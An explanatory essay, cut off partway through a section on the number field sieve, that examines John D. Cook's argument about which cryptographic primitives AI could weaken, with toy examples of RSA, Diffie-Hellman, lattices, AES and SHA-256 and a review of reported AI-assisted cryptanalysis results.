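# John D. Cook's "Cryptography in the Age of AI": which cryptographic primitives could AI weaken?

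## What does the essay claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Cryptography uses mathematics to stop outsiders from reading a message, altering it unnoticed or forging its sender's name. Engineers build secure systems from a small set of components called primitives. Ciphers scramble data, hash functions reduce data to a short fingerprint, and public-key schemes let strangers agree on a secret or check a signature. Nobody has proved that the primitives in everyday use are secure. People trust them because many skilled people have tried for years or decades to find an efficient attack and failed. In 2026 AI systems began to settle long-open problems in mathematics, and people who depend on cryptography began to ask whether these systems would also find attacks that humans had missed.

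In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook (2026) considers which cryptographic primitives AI could weaken. He published the post, which is about 300 words long, on his consulting business's blog on 28 November 2026, and he cites no inside information. A week later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement disclosing weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

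Cook has a PhD in applied mathematics from the University of Texas, where he researched nonlinear partial differential equations. After a postdoctoral post at Vanderbilt, he left academia for software development. In 2000 he joined the MD Anderson Cancer Center, where he managed software projects and then worked as a statistician on clinical trials. He now runs a consultancy in Houston and writes a blog on mathematics and computing. He often writes about cryptography, but his own research is in other fields, so the essay gives the judgement of a well-informed mathematician rather than a professional cryptanalyst.

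### The claims in order

Cook opens with a rumour that AI labs may be withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. His one piece of evidence is that AI-assisted proofs had recently appeared in many areas of mathematics but were conspicuously missing from cryptography, though he adds that "supporting evidence is not proof". His observation holds better for proofs than for attacks, since AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks on two cryptographic algorithms were already public by September.

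Cryptographers have long accepted that a large enough quantum computer would break the public-key systems that depend on factoring integers or on the discrete logarithm problem. Cook asks what would happen if someone found a radically better algorithm for ordinary, or "classical", computers. An attacker with such an algorithm would not have to wait for new hardware.

In the central part of the essay, Cook sorts primitives by how much mathematical structure they contain, an idea he takes from Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes mathematics with muddle. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), the two main public-key families of the past decades, have a great deal of structure. Cook writes that someone with a quantum computer, "or possibly" a mathematical discovery, could exploit it. The cipher AES and the hash function SHA-256 have much more muddle, and "few people believe" that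 quantum computers or mathematical breakthroughs threaten them. Cook is reporting expert opinion here and offers no theorem to support it. Lattice-based cryptography, the basis of the main replacements for RSA and ECC, also has a lot of structure. Experts believe that it resists quantum computers. Cook points to no weakness in it, but writes that he doesn't "see why it should be immune" to new mathematics.

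Cook separates the structured primitives from the muddled ones but does not rank the primitives within each group, so he does not say whether lattices are in more danger than RSA. Two days later, the security writer Bruce Schneier did compare them in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026). He called lattice schemes easier targets than RSA, because researchers have studied them for less time, and put elliptic curves somewhere between the two.

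Cook ends with the rumour that a big lab has broken public-key cryptography and kept quiet. He writes that "maybe" this is so, but gives a reason to think it "might not be the case". AI systems had been proving statements that most mathematicians already believed. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would not decrypt anything, because an attack needs a new idea. Cook grants that AI "may very well" help someone find such an idea, but he thinks this would take more creativity than settling a conjecture.

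Two of Cook's earlier posts show the same attitude. In *Quantum Y2K* (March 2026), he doubted that quantum computing will become practical but still supported preparing for it, because being unprepared could lead to a collapse of the financial system. In October, he described how researchers at Anthropic had reconstructed the origin of the seeds behind a set of US government elliptic curves, which cleared the curves of a long-standing suspicion of sabotage. He cautioned in a footnote that this does not make language models a threat to encryption, since the search relied heavily on brute force.

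### Ciphers, hashes and public keys

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and to decrypt. AES, the standard one, passes each block of data through repeated rounds of substitution and mixing, with key material added in every round. This leaves no simple equation for an attacker to solve. The best published general method for finding an AES key is only slightly faster than trying keys until one works.

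A hash function has no key. SHA-256 turns any input, from a password to a film, into a 256-bit fingerprint. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint (a preimage) or any two inputs that share one (a collision). These properties can fail separately. Researchers broke the older function MD5 in 2004 by producing collisions, but recovering an unknown input from its MD5 fingerprint is still impractical in general, as Cook explains in *Taxis and hash functions*. The post's example is a 2014 release of New York taxi records in which the city had replaced licence numbers with their MD5 fingerprints. The records were easy to unmask because there are so few licence numbers that anyone can hash them all and compare, which would have worked against SHA-256 too.

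Symmetric ciphers require both sides to share a key. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers establish one by using a pair of keys, one published and one secret. When a browser opens a secure web page, it uses the site's public key to check that it has reached the right site, and the two sides agree on a fresh secret over the open network. A symmetric cipher such as AES then encrypts the traffic. If the public-key step fails, an eavesdropper obtains the AES key without attacking AES. The US standards agency NIST applies the same reasoning in the December 2025 draft of its *Recommendation for Key Management*, where the weakest component determines the strength of the whole system.

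### RSA with small numbers

RSA, published in 1977, uses a public key and a secret key. The owner picks two primes, here p = 61 and q = 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The least common multiple of p − 1 = 60 and q − 1 = 52 is 780. The owner chooses a public exponent that shares no factor with 780, say e = 17, then finds a secret exponent d such that 17 × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 780. Here d = 413, because 17 × 413 = 7021 = 9 × 780 + 1. The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps 413 and the two primes secret.

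Anyone can send the number 65 to the key's owner by computing the remainder when 65^17 is divided by 3233, which is 2790, and sending that instead. The owner raises 2790 to the secret exponent, 413, and again divides by 3233 to get the remainder 65. To sign a document whose fingerprint is 65, the owner computes the remainder of 65^413 the same way and obtains 588. Anyone can then compute the remainder of 588^17, get 65 and conclude that the holder of the secret key signed the document.

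An attacker sees 3233 and 17. The obvious way to find the secret exponent is to factor 3233, which is quick for a number this small. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, finds the factor 53 on the sixteenth attempt. The attacker can then compute the secret exponent, 413, just as the owner did. In a 2048-bit key, each prime has more than 300 decimal digits, and factoring is impractical even with the best published methods, which are far better than trial division. Factoring is enough to break RSA, but nobody knows whether it is necessary, and there could be a way to decrypt messages without finding the primes. Real systems also add formatting and random padding to a message before applying the formula, which matters for some attacks.

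### The other hard problems

The discrete logarithm problem is to find an unknown exponent. It arises in Diffie-Hellman key exchange, where Alice and Bob might use powers of 5 and keep only the remainders on division by 23. Alice picks the secret exponent 6 and publishes the remainder of 5^6, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and publishes the remainder of 5^15, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to recover one of the exponents or find some other way to get 2.

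Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the remainders with points on a curve such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, taken modulo a large prime, and a rule for combining two points into a third. Repeating the rule is easy, but working out the number of repetitions, which is the secret key, is hard if that number is large and random. In October 2026 it emerged that eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates, had used secret keys such as 4, 56 and 115 on a curve with about 2^384 points. The mathematics of the curve was sound, but the keys were so small that, by Cook's account, an attacker could find them by counting up from 1 until the answer fit.

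A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The hard problems are to find a very short step between two of its points, or the grid point nearest to a given position. Both are easy in two dimensions but hard in several hundred, because the running time of every published method grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lattice schemes in use hide their secrets in linear equations with small errors. For example, with the secret numbers 3 and 5 and arithmetic modulo 17, the key's owner might compute 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves remainder 7, then add an error of 1 and publish 8. Without the errors, an attacker could recover both secrets from two such equations by schoolbook elimination. With them, elimination multiplies the errors until they hide the answer, and recovering the secrets amounts to finding a nearby lattice point. The US standards ML-KEM, for key exchange,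 and ML-DSA, for signatures, use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry keeps keys small and computation fast but might also help an attacker.

### Security levels

Cryptographers compare different primitives by their security level. A level of b bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^b operations, so each added bit doubles the work. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need roughly 10^19 years to try 2^128 keys. NIST lists AES with a 128-bit key, elliptic-curve signatures with a 256-bit key and the smallest version of ML-KEM as suitable for data that needs 128 bits of security. SHA-256 produces 256-bit fingerprints but also provides 128 bits of security against collisions, because a matching pair is likely among 2^128 random fingerprints.

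RSA's structure helps attackers much more than that of AES or elliptic curves. Cook puts a 2048-bit RSA key at 107 bits of security, and other formulas put it a few bits higher. The gap between a key's length and its security level roughly measures how much mathematics has already helped attackers. That gap is almost nothing for AES, half the bits for elliptic curves, and about 95 per cent of them for RSA. By the same formula, an 862-bit RSA number has 74 bits of security. Eric Lu factored one in September 2026, using computing time estimated to cost $400,000. Factoring a 2048-bit number would take about ten billion times as much work, which at the same price per operation would cost several quadrillion dollars. A better algorithm would lower that cost, and Cook's question about classical algorithms is how much lower it could go.

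### What quantum computers would change

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that efficiently factors integers and solves discrete logarithms. It exploits a repeating pattern in the powers of a number, which a quantum computer can detect without listing the powers one by one. On a large, reliable quantum computer it would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, and longer keys would help little. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies to far more problems but gives a much smaller speedup. It reduces a brute-force search of 2^b trials to about 2^(b/2) quantum steps. Breaking AES-128 would take about 2^64 steps, most of which have to run one after another, and a 256-bit key would restore the security margin. Finding a SHA-256 preimage would still take about 2^128 steps. No published quantum algorithm more than slightly reduces the work of attacking lattice-based schemes.

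No quantum computer today can run Shor's algorithm at a useful size. Cook remarks in *Quantum Y2K* that existing ones cannot factor 21 without cheating. But estimates of the hardware needed are falling. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that early projections for one 2026 design cut the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break 2048-bit RSA from millions to under 100,000 in some cases. The matter is urgent even before such a machine exists, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and because a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into use, by a NIST estimate that AI Frontiers cites. NIST therefore ran a public competition for post-quantum cryptography, schemes that run on ordinary computers and resist quantum ones, and issued ML-KEM and ML-DSA as standards in 2024.

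"Post-quantum" means resistant to known quantum algorithms. Post-quantum schemes have no special protection against a new classical attack, so Cook can accept that the lattice schemes are quantum-resistant without calling them safe from advances in mathematics. He has also warned that trust in new algorithms takes many years to build. Some systems hedge by running an old and a new key exchange together. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, combines elliptic curves with ML-KEM, so that a flaw in ML-KEM leaves users no less secure than they were with elliptic curves alone.

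### Four meanings of "weakened"

In his one-line summary of the post, Cook asks which primitives are likely to be "weakened" by AI results, but in the essay he mostly writes about breaking them. He defines neither word, and whether his assessment is right depends on what they mean. Schneier makes the basic distinction between a publishable result, even one that stuns the field, and a result that breaks real traffic. Designers expect attacks to improve, so they leave a security margin. Judging Cook's assessment requires separate names for four kinds of result.

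An *asymptotic improvement* makes the work an attack requires grow more slowly as the inputs become very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best known attack on a scheme of size n takes 2^(0.30n) steps, and a new one takes 2^(0.29n + 20). The new attack is faster only when n exceeds 2,000. If the scheme is used at n = 400, the old attack takes 2^120 steps and the new one takes 2^136, so the discovery doesn't immediately affect anyone's security, though it may matter later if others build on the idea.

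A *faster but infeasible attack* beats earlier methods at the sizes in use but remains beyond the reach of any computer. For example, an attack that cuts a cipher's security from 128 bits to 120 is 256 times faster but still infeasible. Such an attack can still lead people to abandon a scheme, because standards bodies set security thresholds well above what anyone can compute. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a nearly 50-year-old encryption scheme that had reached the final round of NIST's evaluation. AI Frontiers reported that preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds. No one had recovered a key.

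Cryptanalysts also publish *attacks on reduced versions*, in which they remove some of a cipher's rounds or shrink its parameters and break the result. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simplified AES in 2026. Such attacks don't break the full cipher, and the number of rounds still unbroken roughly indicates its security margin. AI Frontiers adds that a series of progressively harder versions could serve as training problems for AI, since a program can immediately check whether an attack has found the key.

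A *practical break* recovers keys, forges signatures or produces collisions at the sizes used in practice, on hardware somebody can afford. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate built on maps between elliptic curves, with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. SIKE had already passed early rounds of NIST's evaluation.

A practical attack on a cryptographic primitive may work against only some uses of it. A September 2026 post on Schneier's blog describes a new attack on RSA signatures. Its discoverers tested it on a 1024-bit key and forged signatures without learning the secret key, using 1,380 processor-core-years of computing over five months. The attack is somewhat faster than factoring, but it works only on signatures without padding, and RSA systems generally use padding.

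## Why does Cook expect AES and SHA-256 to hold?

Cook puts AES and SHA-256 in the safer group because they have a "high ratio of muddle to mathematics". He borrows the terms from the British mathematician Ian Cassels, who said, "Cryptography is a mixture of mathematics and muddle ..." Neither Cook nor Schneier, who quotes the same sentence, gives a source.

Cassels (1922–2015) was a number theorist at Cambridge. *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics* (Shiu, 2024) lists him among the eminent mathematicians who worked at Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. His student Bryan Birch supervised Clifford Cocks, who secretly invented the RSA public-key cryptosystem for the British government before its public inventors did. Shiu writes that a seminar Birch gave on factoring methods informed Cocks's work.

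A good design needs both ingredients of Cassels's mixture. Anderson (2020), *Cryptography*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, gives an example. Two parties share two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂. To show that nobody has altered a message M, the sender attaches a tag, the remainder of k₁ × M + k₂ on division by a large prime. An outsider who sees one message and its tag can't forge a tag for another message, even with unlimited computing power, because every possible tag fits some pair of secrets.

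That guarantee disappears if the parties use the same secrets twice. Suppose the prime is 101 and the secrets are 7 and 20. Message 5 gets the tag 55, and message 9 gets the tag 83. The tags differ by 28 and the messages by 4, so an attacker can work out that the first secret is 28 ÷ 4 = 7, and then find the second. Practical systems that use tags of this kind therefore take the second secret from a cipher such as AES, which produces a new, unpredictable value for each message and so prevents this calculation.

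### Why public keys need structure

Public-key schemes contain more mathematics than ciphers because their task is harder. Anderson describes public-key encryption as a computation that anyone can perform but only the holder of a secret, called a trapdoor, can reverse. This requires an exact mathematical relationship between the published key and the secret key. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, Alice and Bob arrive at the same number because raising 5 to the power 6 and then to the power 15 gives the same result as using 15 first and then 6. Thoroughly scrambled functions lack this regularity, so two people who applied theirs in different orders would get different numbers.

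Attackers can use the same regularities. RSA, for example, preserves multiplication. With the toy key from the RSA example (modulus 3233, public exponent 17), 2 encrypts to 1752 and 3 encrypts to 1211. An outsider who intercepts 1211 can multiply it by 1752 and take the remainder after dividing by 3233, which is 824. The key's owner will decrypt 824 as 6, so the outsider has doubled a number without knowing what it was. Random padding prevents this. The usual padding method for encryption uses a hash function, so RSA in practice contains some muddle too. But padding doesn't stop an attacker who can factor the modulus.

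A symmetric cipher needs no trapdoor, because the receiver has the same key as the sender and runs the steps backwards. A hash function needs none either, because nobody needs to run it backwards. Designers of both can therefore choose the steps for speed and disorder.

Digital signatures are an exception to Cook's grouping, because a signature scheme can have a public key and still rest on muddle alone. Anderson describes one that Leslie Lamport devised. The signer generates 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the fingerprint of each number. To sign a document, the signer computes its SHA-256 fingerprint and reveals one number from each pair, the left if the corresponding bit is 0 and the right if it is 1. Anyone can check the revealed numbers against the published fingerprints. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the missing numbers.

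Each Lamport key can sign only once, and a signature is about 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Ralph Merkle found a way to combine many one-time keys under a single public key. In 2024, NIST issued SLH-DSA, a standard for hash-based signatures, alongside the lattice standards. By Cook's criterion, SLH-DSA is in the same category as SHA-256.

Nobody has found an equally good way for strangers to agree on a secret using only the kind of scrambling found in AES and SHA-256. Merkle devised a method in the 1970s that uses only such scrambling, but an eavesdropper can defeat it with roughly the square of the users' effort. If Alice and Bob each do a million steps, the eavesdropper needs about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage. Modern systems therefore depend most on structured mathematics for key exchange.

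### A round of AES

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts 16 bytes at a time. It arranges them in a four-by-four square, adds key material and then runs ten rounds. Each round first substitutes every byte using a fixed table of 256 entries, which turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 99, 124, 119 and 123. AES then shifts the second row of the square by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three. Next it mixes the four bytes of each column by matrix multiplication, except in the last round. Finally it adds 16 more bytes of key material. A change to one input byte affects a whole column after one round and can affect all 16 bytes after two.

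Three of these steps are linear, which means every output bit is a sum of input and key bits. An attacker could break a cipher built from those three alone with the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, however many rounds it had. The substitution table prevents this because it is not linear. If it followed a linear rule, its entries for 0, 1 and 2 would determine the entry for 3, which would be 104 instead of 123.

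Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, built the table by taking reciprocals in a number system with 256 elements and scrambling the result. Anderson notes that this construction gives tight bounds on how well two important families of attack can work. AES thus contains a good deal of mathematics, but most of it helps the defender calculate how strong the cipher is against known attacks.

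Linear cryptanalysis, one of those two families, shows why designers repeat the round so many times. The attacker looks for sums of input, output and key bits that are equal slightly more often than chance. In one of Anderson's examples, a relation across a substitution table holds 13 times out of 16. Exploiting a relation that holds with probability ½ + 1/M takes about M² known messages, or only about 10 in this example. To cross several rounds, the attacker has to chain such relations, and the advantage over chance shrinks with every link. If the relations are independent, a chain of ten requires about 48,000 messages and a chain of twenty nearly 600 million. A cipher is safe from this method once the attack requires more messages than can exist, which for AES means more than 2^128 different blocks.

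Calculations like this cover only known methods. Anderson writes that resistance to all known attacks is little evidence of resistance to new kinds, and that a general proof of security for a block cipher would seem to settle questions as deep as P versus NP. Without such a proof, the case for AES rests on 25 years of failed attacks.

### A step of SHA-256

SHA-256 divides its input into blocks of 512 bits and keeps a running state of eight 32-bit words. For each block, it expands the 16 words of input into 64 and carries out one step for each word. In a step, it adds the word to a fixed constant and to several rotated and combined copies of the state words. Two of the eight state words receive new values, and the other six move along one place. After the last step, SHA-256 adds the state from before the block to the new state. Anyone who knows the input block could undo the individual steps,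 but this final addition prevents them from working back to the earlier state.

Much of the muddle comes from combining operations that don't fit together algebraically. Ordinary addition carries from one bit to the next, so adding 1 to 3 turns the bits 011 into 100 and changes all three. Bitwise addition does not carry, so the same inputs give 010 and only one bit changes. An equation that is short in one kind of arithmetic becomes very long in the other. SHA-256 uses both in every step, so neither describes the whole function simply.

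### What structure costs in key length

For 128 bits of security, NIST calls for an elliptic-curve key of about 256 bits or an RSA key of 3,072 bits, and Anderson gives the same figures. For 256 bits of security, NIST doubles the length of the AES and elliptic-curve keys but makes the RSA key five times longer, at 15,360 bits.

RSA needs such long keys because factoring methods exploit the structure of whole numbers. Elliptic curve keys need twice as many bits as their security level because the best general attack takes about √n steps on a curve with n points. This attack searches for a coincidence among combinations of points, and it works in any group, with or without further structure. A collision search on SHA-256 likewise takes about the square root of the number of possible outputs, so SHA-256 has at most 128 bits of security against collisions.

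The mathematics of well-chosen elliptic curves has so far given attackers almost no extra help. But Cook is concerned about structure that attackers have not yet learned to use, so key length is a poor guide to future danger.

### Testing the rule on SIDH, MD5 and SHA-1

The fall of SIDH in 2022 fits Cook's rule well. SIDH was the key-exchange method behind SIKE, the post-quantum candidate that researchers broke on an ordinary PC. Each side's secret was a map between two elliptic curves. For both sides to reach the same shared secret, each also had to publish what its map did to certain points. SIDH had been public for 11 years when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that this extra information was enough to reconstruct the map. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Schemes that hide a map between curves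 without publishing what it does to such points survived.

MD5 and SHA-1 had as little tidy structure as SHA-256, and researchers broke both. Anderson traces the history. Xiaoyun Wang's team produced MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2005, she published a way to find SHA-1 collisions in 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a 160-bit fingerprint should require. Later work reduced this to about 2^60, and researchers from Amsterdam and Google published an actual collision in 2017. Three years later, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin found a more flexible kind of collision that let attackers forge digital certificates for tens of thousands of dollars.

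None of this required deep theory. Wang's method tracks how small differences between two inputs pass through the steps and looks for differences that cancel out. A hash function can be messy and still mix its input too weakly or stop after too few steps. SHA-256 belongs to the same line of designs, though it is longer and more complicated. If it did fail, engineers would already have a replacement in SHA-3, which has a very different internal structure. NIST standardised SHA-3 in 2015 as the winner of a competition for a successor family that began in 2007.

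Cook's rule is most useful for guessing what kind of discovery would break a primitive. A theorem from another field can destroy a structured scheme, while a muddled one is more likely to fall to patient work on its details. The rule doesn't show whether a particular cipher has enough rounds, or predict how suddenly a primitive will fail. SIDH and RSA are both highly structured, but SIDH was broken in one step, while RSA keys have lost strength gradually over decades. SHA-1, a muddled design, also failed gradually, and its users had 12 years between the first serious attack and the first collision.

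The history also shows a gap in Cook's argument. The expert opinion he reports concerns quantum computers and "mathematical breakthroughs", but an attacker may need neither. Anderson describes modern attacks on ciphers as guessing bits, searching for patterns and sorting the results, which takes "ingenuity and persistence rather than anything particularly highbrow". AI agents have plenty of persistence because they can work on a problem for days without a break.

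### Claude's attack on seven rounds of AES

The most direct evidence on AI and AES comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026). The model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a gain of eight to ten bits, depending on how one measures running time.

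The attack is far from practical even against the shortened cipher. It takes about 2^89 operations and requires the attacker to have 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the unknown key. A machine that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would need more than a trillion years to do this. Human researchers had already attacked seven rounds in this theoretical sense, so the result didn't increase the number of rounds that can be attacked. AES-128 still has three rounds beyond that number, and AES-256, which uses 14 rounds, has more. The best general attack on the full ten rounds takes about 2^126 operations, by Anderson's figures, compared with an average of 2^127 for trying keys one by one.

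Anthropic reports that the model did the work almost entirely by itself, for about $100,000. At first it reported of AES that "there's nothing easy to find" and proposed switching to another cipher. A researcher with no expertise in cryptography sent a few short messages telling it to stay with AES and look for something worth publishing. The main idea came three days after the last message. In total, the model wrote about a billion tokens, the word fragments that make up its output.

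Checking the result took longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so two researchers spent nearly a month working through the argument before they were confident it was correct. Anthropic also consulted academics.

A comparison from the same project supports Cook's rule. For about the same money, the model halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme with a lattice structure, but took less than ten bits off the strength of a shortened version of AES, which is more muddled. However, cryptanalysts had studied AES for much longer than HAWK, and two cases aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to structure.

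Results on less famous ciphers are more worrying for anyone who relies on muddle for security. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 units of work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer, cutting the work by a factor of very roughly a trillion. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that Anderson helped to design. It improved existing attacks on the hash function SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten.

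### Green, Schneier and the security margin

In October 2026 two well-known cryptographers disagreed about how much AI will threaten ciphers. Matthew Green, of Johns Hopkins University, had been writing posts about AI's potential to far outperform humans at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, called these posts "rather pessimistic" and was more hopeful because he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". Green's concern goes further than Cook's because it includes AES.

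Schneier replied in two sentences and said he was working on a longer version, but much of his reasoning is already in his other writing. In June, he pointed out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that an extra bit of key doubles an attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's. An essay from 2018, which Schneier quoted again in November, applies the same idea to cipher design. He imagines a version of AES with a 512-bit key, 512-bit blocks and 128 rounds. Unless mathematics turns out to be fundamentally different from what we think, he writes, it would be secure "until computers are made of something other than matter". If each round takes the same time per byte, such a cipher would be about 13 times slower than AES-128, which many applications could tolerate.

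Extra rounds help only against attacks that need more computation with every round. In 1999 Alex Biryukov and David Wagner described "slide attacks", which work on a cipher with any number of rounds as long as the rounds are all the same. AES avoids them by putting a different constant into the key material for each round. A new attack that worked regardless of the number of rounds for some other reason would defeat Schneier's imaginary cipher as well. Schneier is confident and Green is pessimistic, and their real disagreement is about this kind of discovery.

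Anderson recalls that Serpent, his team's entry in the AES competition, had a much larger security margin than Rijndael, which became AES, but Rijndael was faster. At the final conference, Rijndael received 86 votes, Serpent 59, and Twofish, which Schneier helped to design, 31. The experts chose a fast cipher with enough margin over a slower one with more. Anderson nevertheless advises against installing Serpent as a backup, because a fatal mistake in software that has to choose between ciphers is much more likely than a failure of AES.

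The evidence so far favours Schneier on the full ciphers. A roughly trillionfold improvement in the attack on 13 rounds of LEA still left 11 rounds that the attack didn't reach, so the designers' safety margin was large enough. But the same result supports Green on the speed of progress. Schneier wrote in early June that "AI isn't advancing cryptography", and Anthropic announced its attacks eight weeks later. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013), he had quoted a saying from inside the agency: "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse." The 256-bit keys he recommended there against quantum computers would also be an easy precaution against a better attack on AES-128.

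### Schneier's ranking

On 30 November Schneier used Cassels's remark to draw the same distinction as Cook. He wrote that public-key algorithms have a much higher ratio of mathematics to muddle than ciphers and hash functions, which makes them "easier targets for superhuman mathematical research techniques". Among the public-key families, he ranked lattices as the easiest targets, followed by elliptic curves, with RSA and Diffie-Hellman the hardest.

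Schneier bases his order on how long each family has been studied. The ratio of mathematics to muddle can't produce that order, because all three families are highly structured. SIDH supports him, since it was only 11 years old when it was broken. The August 2026 attack on McEliece fits less well, because that scheme is almost as old as RSA. Age seems to matter mainly as a sign of how many capable people have tried to break a scheme, and far fewer have worked on breaking McEliece than on factoring.

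Anderson reached part of the same ranking by different reasoning. In 2020 he thought a better algorithm for attacking elliptic curves was a more likely threat to public-key cryptography than a quantum computer, because elliptic curves have a lot of structure and some of the world's best pure mathematicians study them. He named RSA as one of the systems people could fall back on. Schneier trusts a problem more when it has survived expert attention, whereas Anderson expects continued attention to produce new results. Both can be right, because years without a break suggest that the methods already tried won't work, but active research keeps producing new ones.

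If all the public-key families failed, we would have to rely entirely on the group Cook considers safer, which includes AES and SHA-256. Schneier argued in 2018 that this would be workable. Kerberos, a system from the 1980s, handles both login and encryption with symmetric cryptography alone, and the GSM mobile phone standard distributes keys the same way to a vast number of users. These systems depend on a central party that knows everyone's keys. Schneier suggested reducing that risk by having, say, five servers each supply part of a key, so that no single one could read the traffic. People might also collect a first key in person, perhaps at the shop where they buy a phone.

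## Could a new classical algorithm defeat RSA and elliptic curves?

Nobody has ruled out a fast way to factor a 2048-bit number on an ordinary computer. Factoring is only assumed to be hard, and quantum algorithms have already undermined that assumption once, as AI Frontiers points out.

A proof that factoring is hard would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, so if factoring is hard, the answer is no. But factoring could be easy even if the answer is no, because it is probably not among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

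Matthew Green wrote, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, that he thought AI was getting good at cryptanalysis at an ideal time, while cryptographers were still choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether" or we turn out to live in Minicrypt, theorists' name for a possible world in which ciphers and hash functions are secure but public-key cryptography is impossible.

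*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) narrows the question for today's RSA users to whether newly discovered algorithms can make factoring feasible at the key sizes in use. The history of factoring gives some idea of how large an improvement that would take.

### From trial division to sieves

Trial division tries every possible divisor up to the square root of n. If n is b bits long, this takes about 2^(b/2) steps, according to *Efficient Factoring and the Number Field Sieve*, so a 2048-bit number would need about 2^1024 steps.

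Faster methods use differences of squares. The toy RSA modulus 3233 equals 57² − 4², which is (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61. An attacker would find this on the first try, because 57 is the first whole number above the square root of 3233. The trick is fast only when the two primes are close together. *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) speeds up the attack on this special case. It also discusses keys with unusually small secret exponents, known to be weak since 1990. Properly generated keys avoid both problems.

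When the primes are far apart, the attacker can instead look for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides (x − y)(x + y), and the greatest common divisor of n and x − y is often one of the primes. *The Number Field Sieve* estimates that a random pair fails no more than about half the time, so a few pairs are enough.

To find such squares, the attacker collects numbers that break up into small primes. Bernstein's *Integer factorization* uses 611 as an example. Adding 611 to a number doesn't change its remainder when divided by 611, so 14 × 625, 64 × 675 and 75 × 686 leave the same remainders as 14², 64² and 75². None of the three products is a square, but their only prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and each prime appears an even number of times when the products are multiplied together. The result is 4,410,000², which leaves the same remainder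 as (14 × 64 × 75)², or 67,200². The greatest common divisor of 611 and 4,410,000 − 67,200 is 47, and the other factor is 13.

For large numbers, a sieve picks out the candidates that have only small prime factors. The attacker then solves a huge system of equations to decide which of them to multiply. Carl Pomerance invented the quadratic sieve, which works this way. By his account, factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible in 1970, and 50-digit numbers were becoming routine by 1980. The quadratic sieve factored a 116-digit number in 1990 and, in 1994, a 129-digit RSA challenge number that *Scientific American* had described as safe for 40 quadrillion years.

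With trial division, adding ten digits to the number being factored multiplies the work by 100,000. The quadratic sieve's running time grows much more slowly. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a paper on running the sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), cites timings for an existing program that takes about one hour on a single processor core for 100 digits, 41 hours for 120 and 11,664 hours for 150. In these timings, every ten additional digits multiply the work by six or seven.

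The candidates in the quadratic sieve are about half as long as n, and numbers that long rarely have only small prime factors. John Pollard proposed the number field sieve in 1988, according to *The Development of the Number Field Sieve* (1993). It replaces each candidate with a pair of much shorter ones, one of which belongs to an extended number system.

Bernstein illustrates this with 611 too, adding √14 to the ordinary numbers. Since 25² = 625 = 611 + 14, the number 25 behaves like √14 when only remainders after division by 611 matter. Bernstein multiplies −11 + 3√14 and 3 + √14 by 64 and 28, the values of the two expressions when 25 replaces √14. The product of all four is the square of 112 − 16√14. Replacing √14 with 25 throughout gives two squares, 1792² and 288², that leave the same remainder. The greatest common divisor of 611 and 1792 + 288 is 13.

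### What the formula gives for 1024 and 2048 bits

Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance, in *Factoring integers with the number field sieve*, estimated how long the general method takes. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as n grows, the number of steps is

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9.

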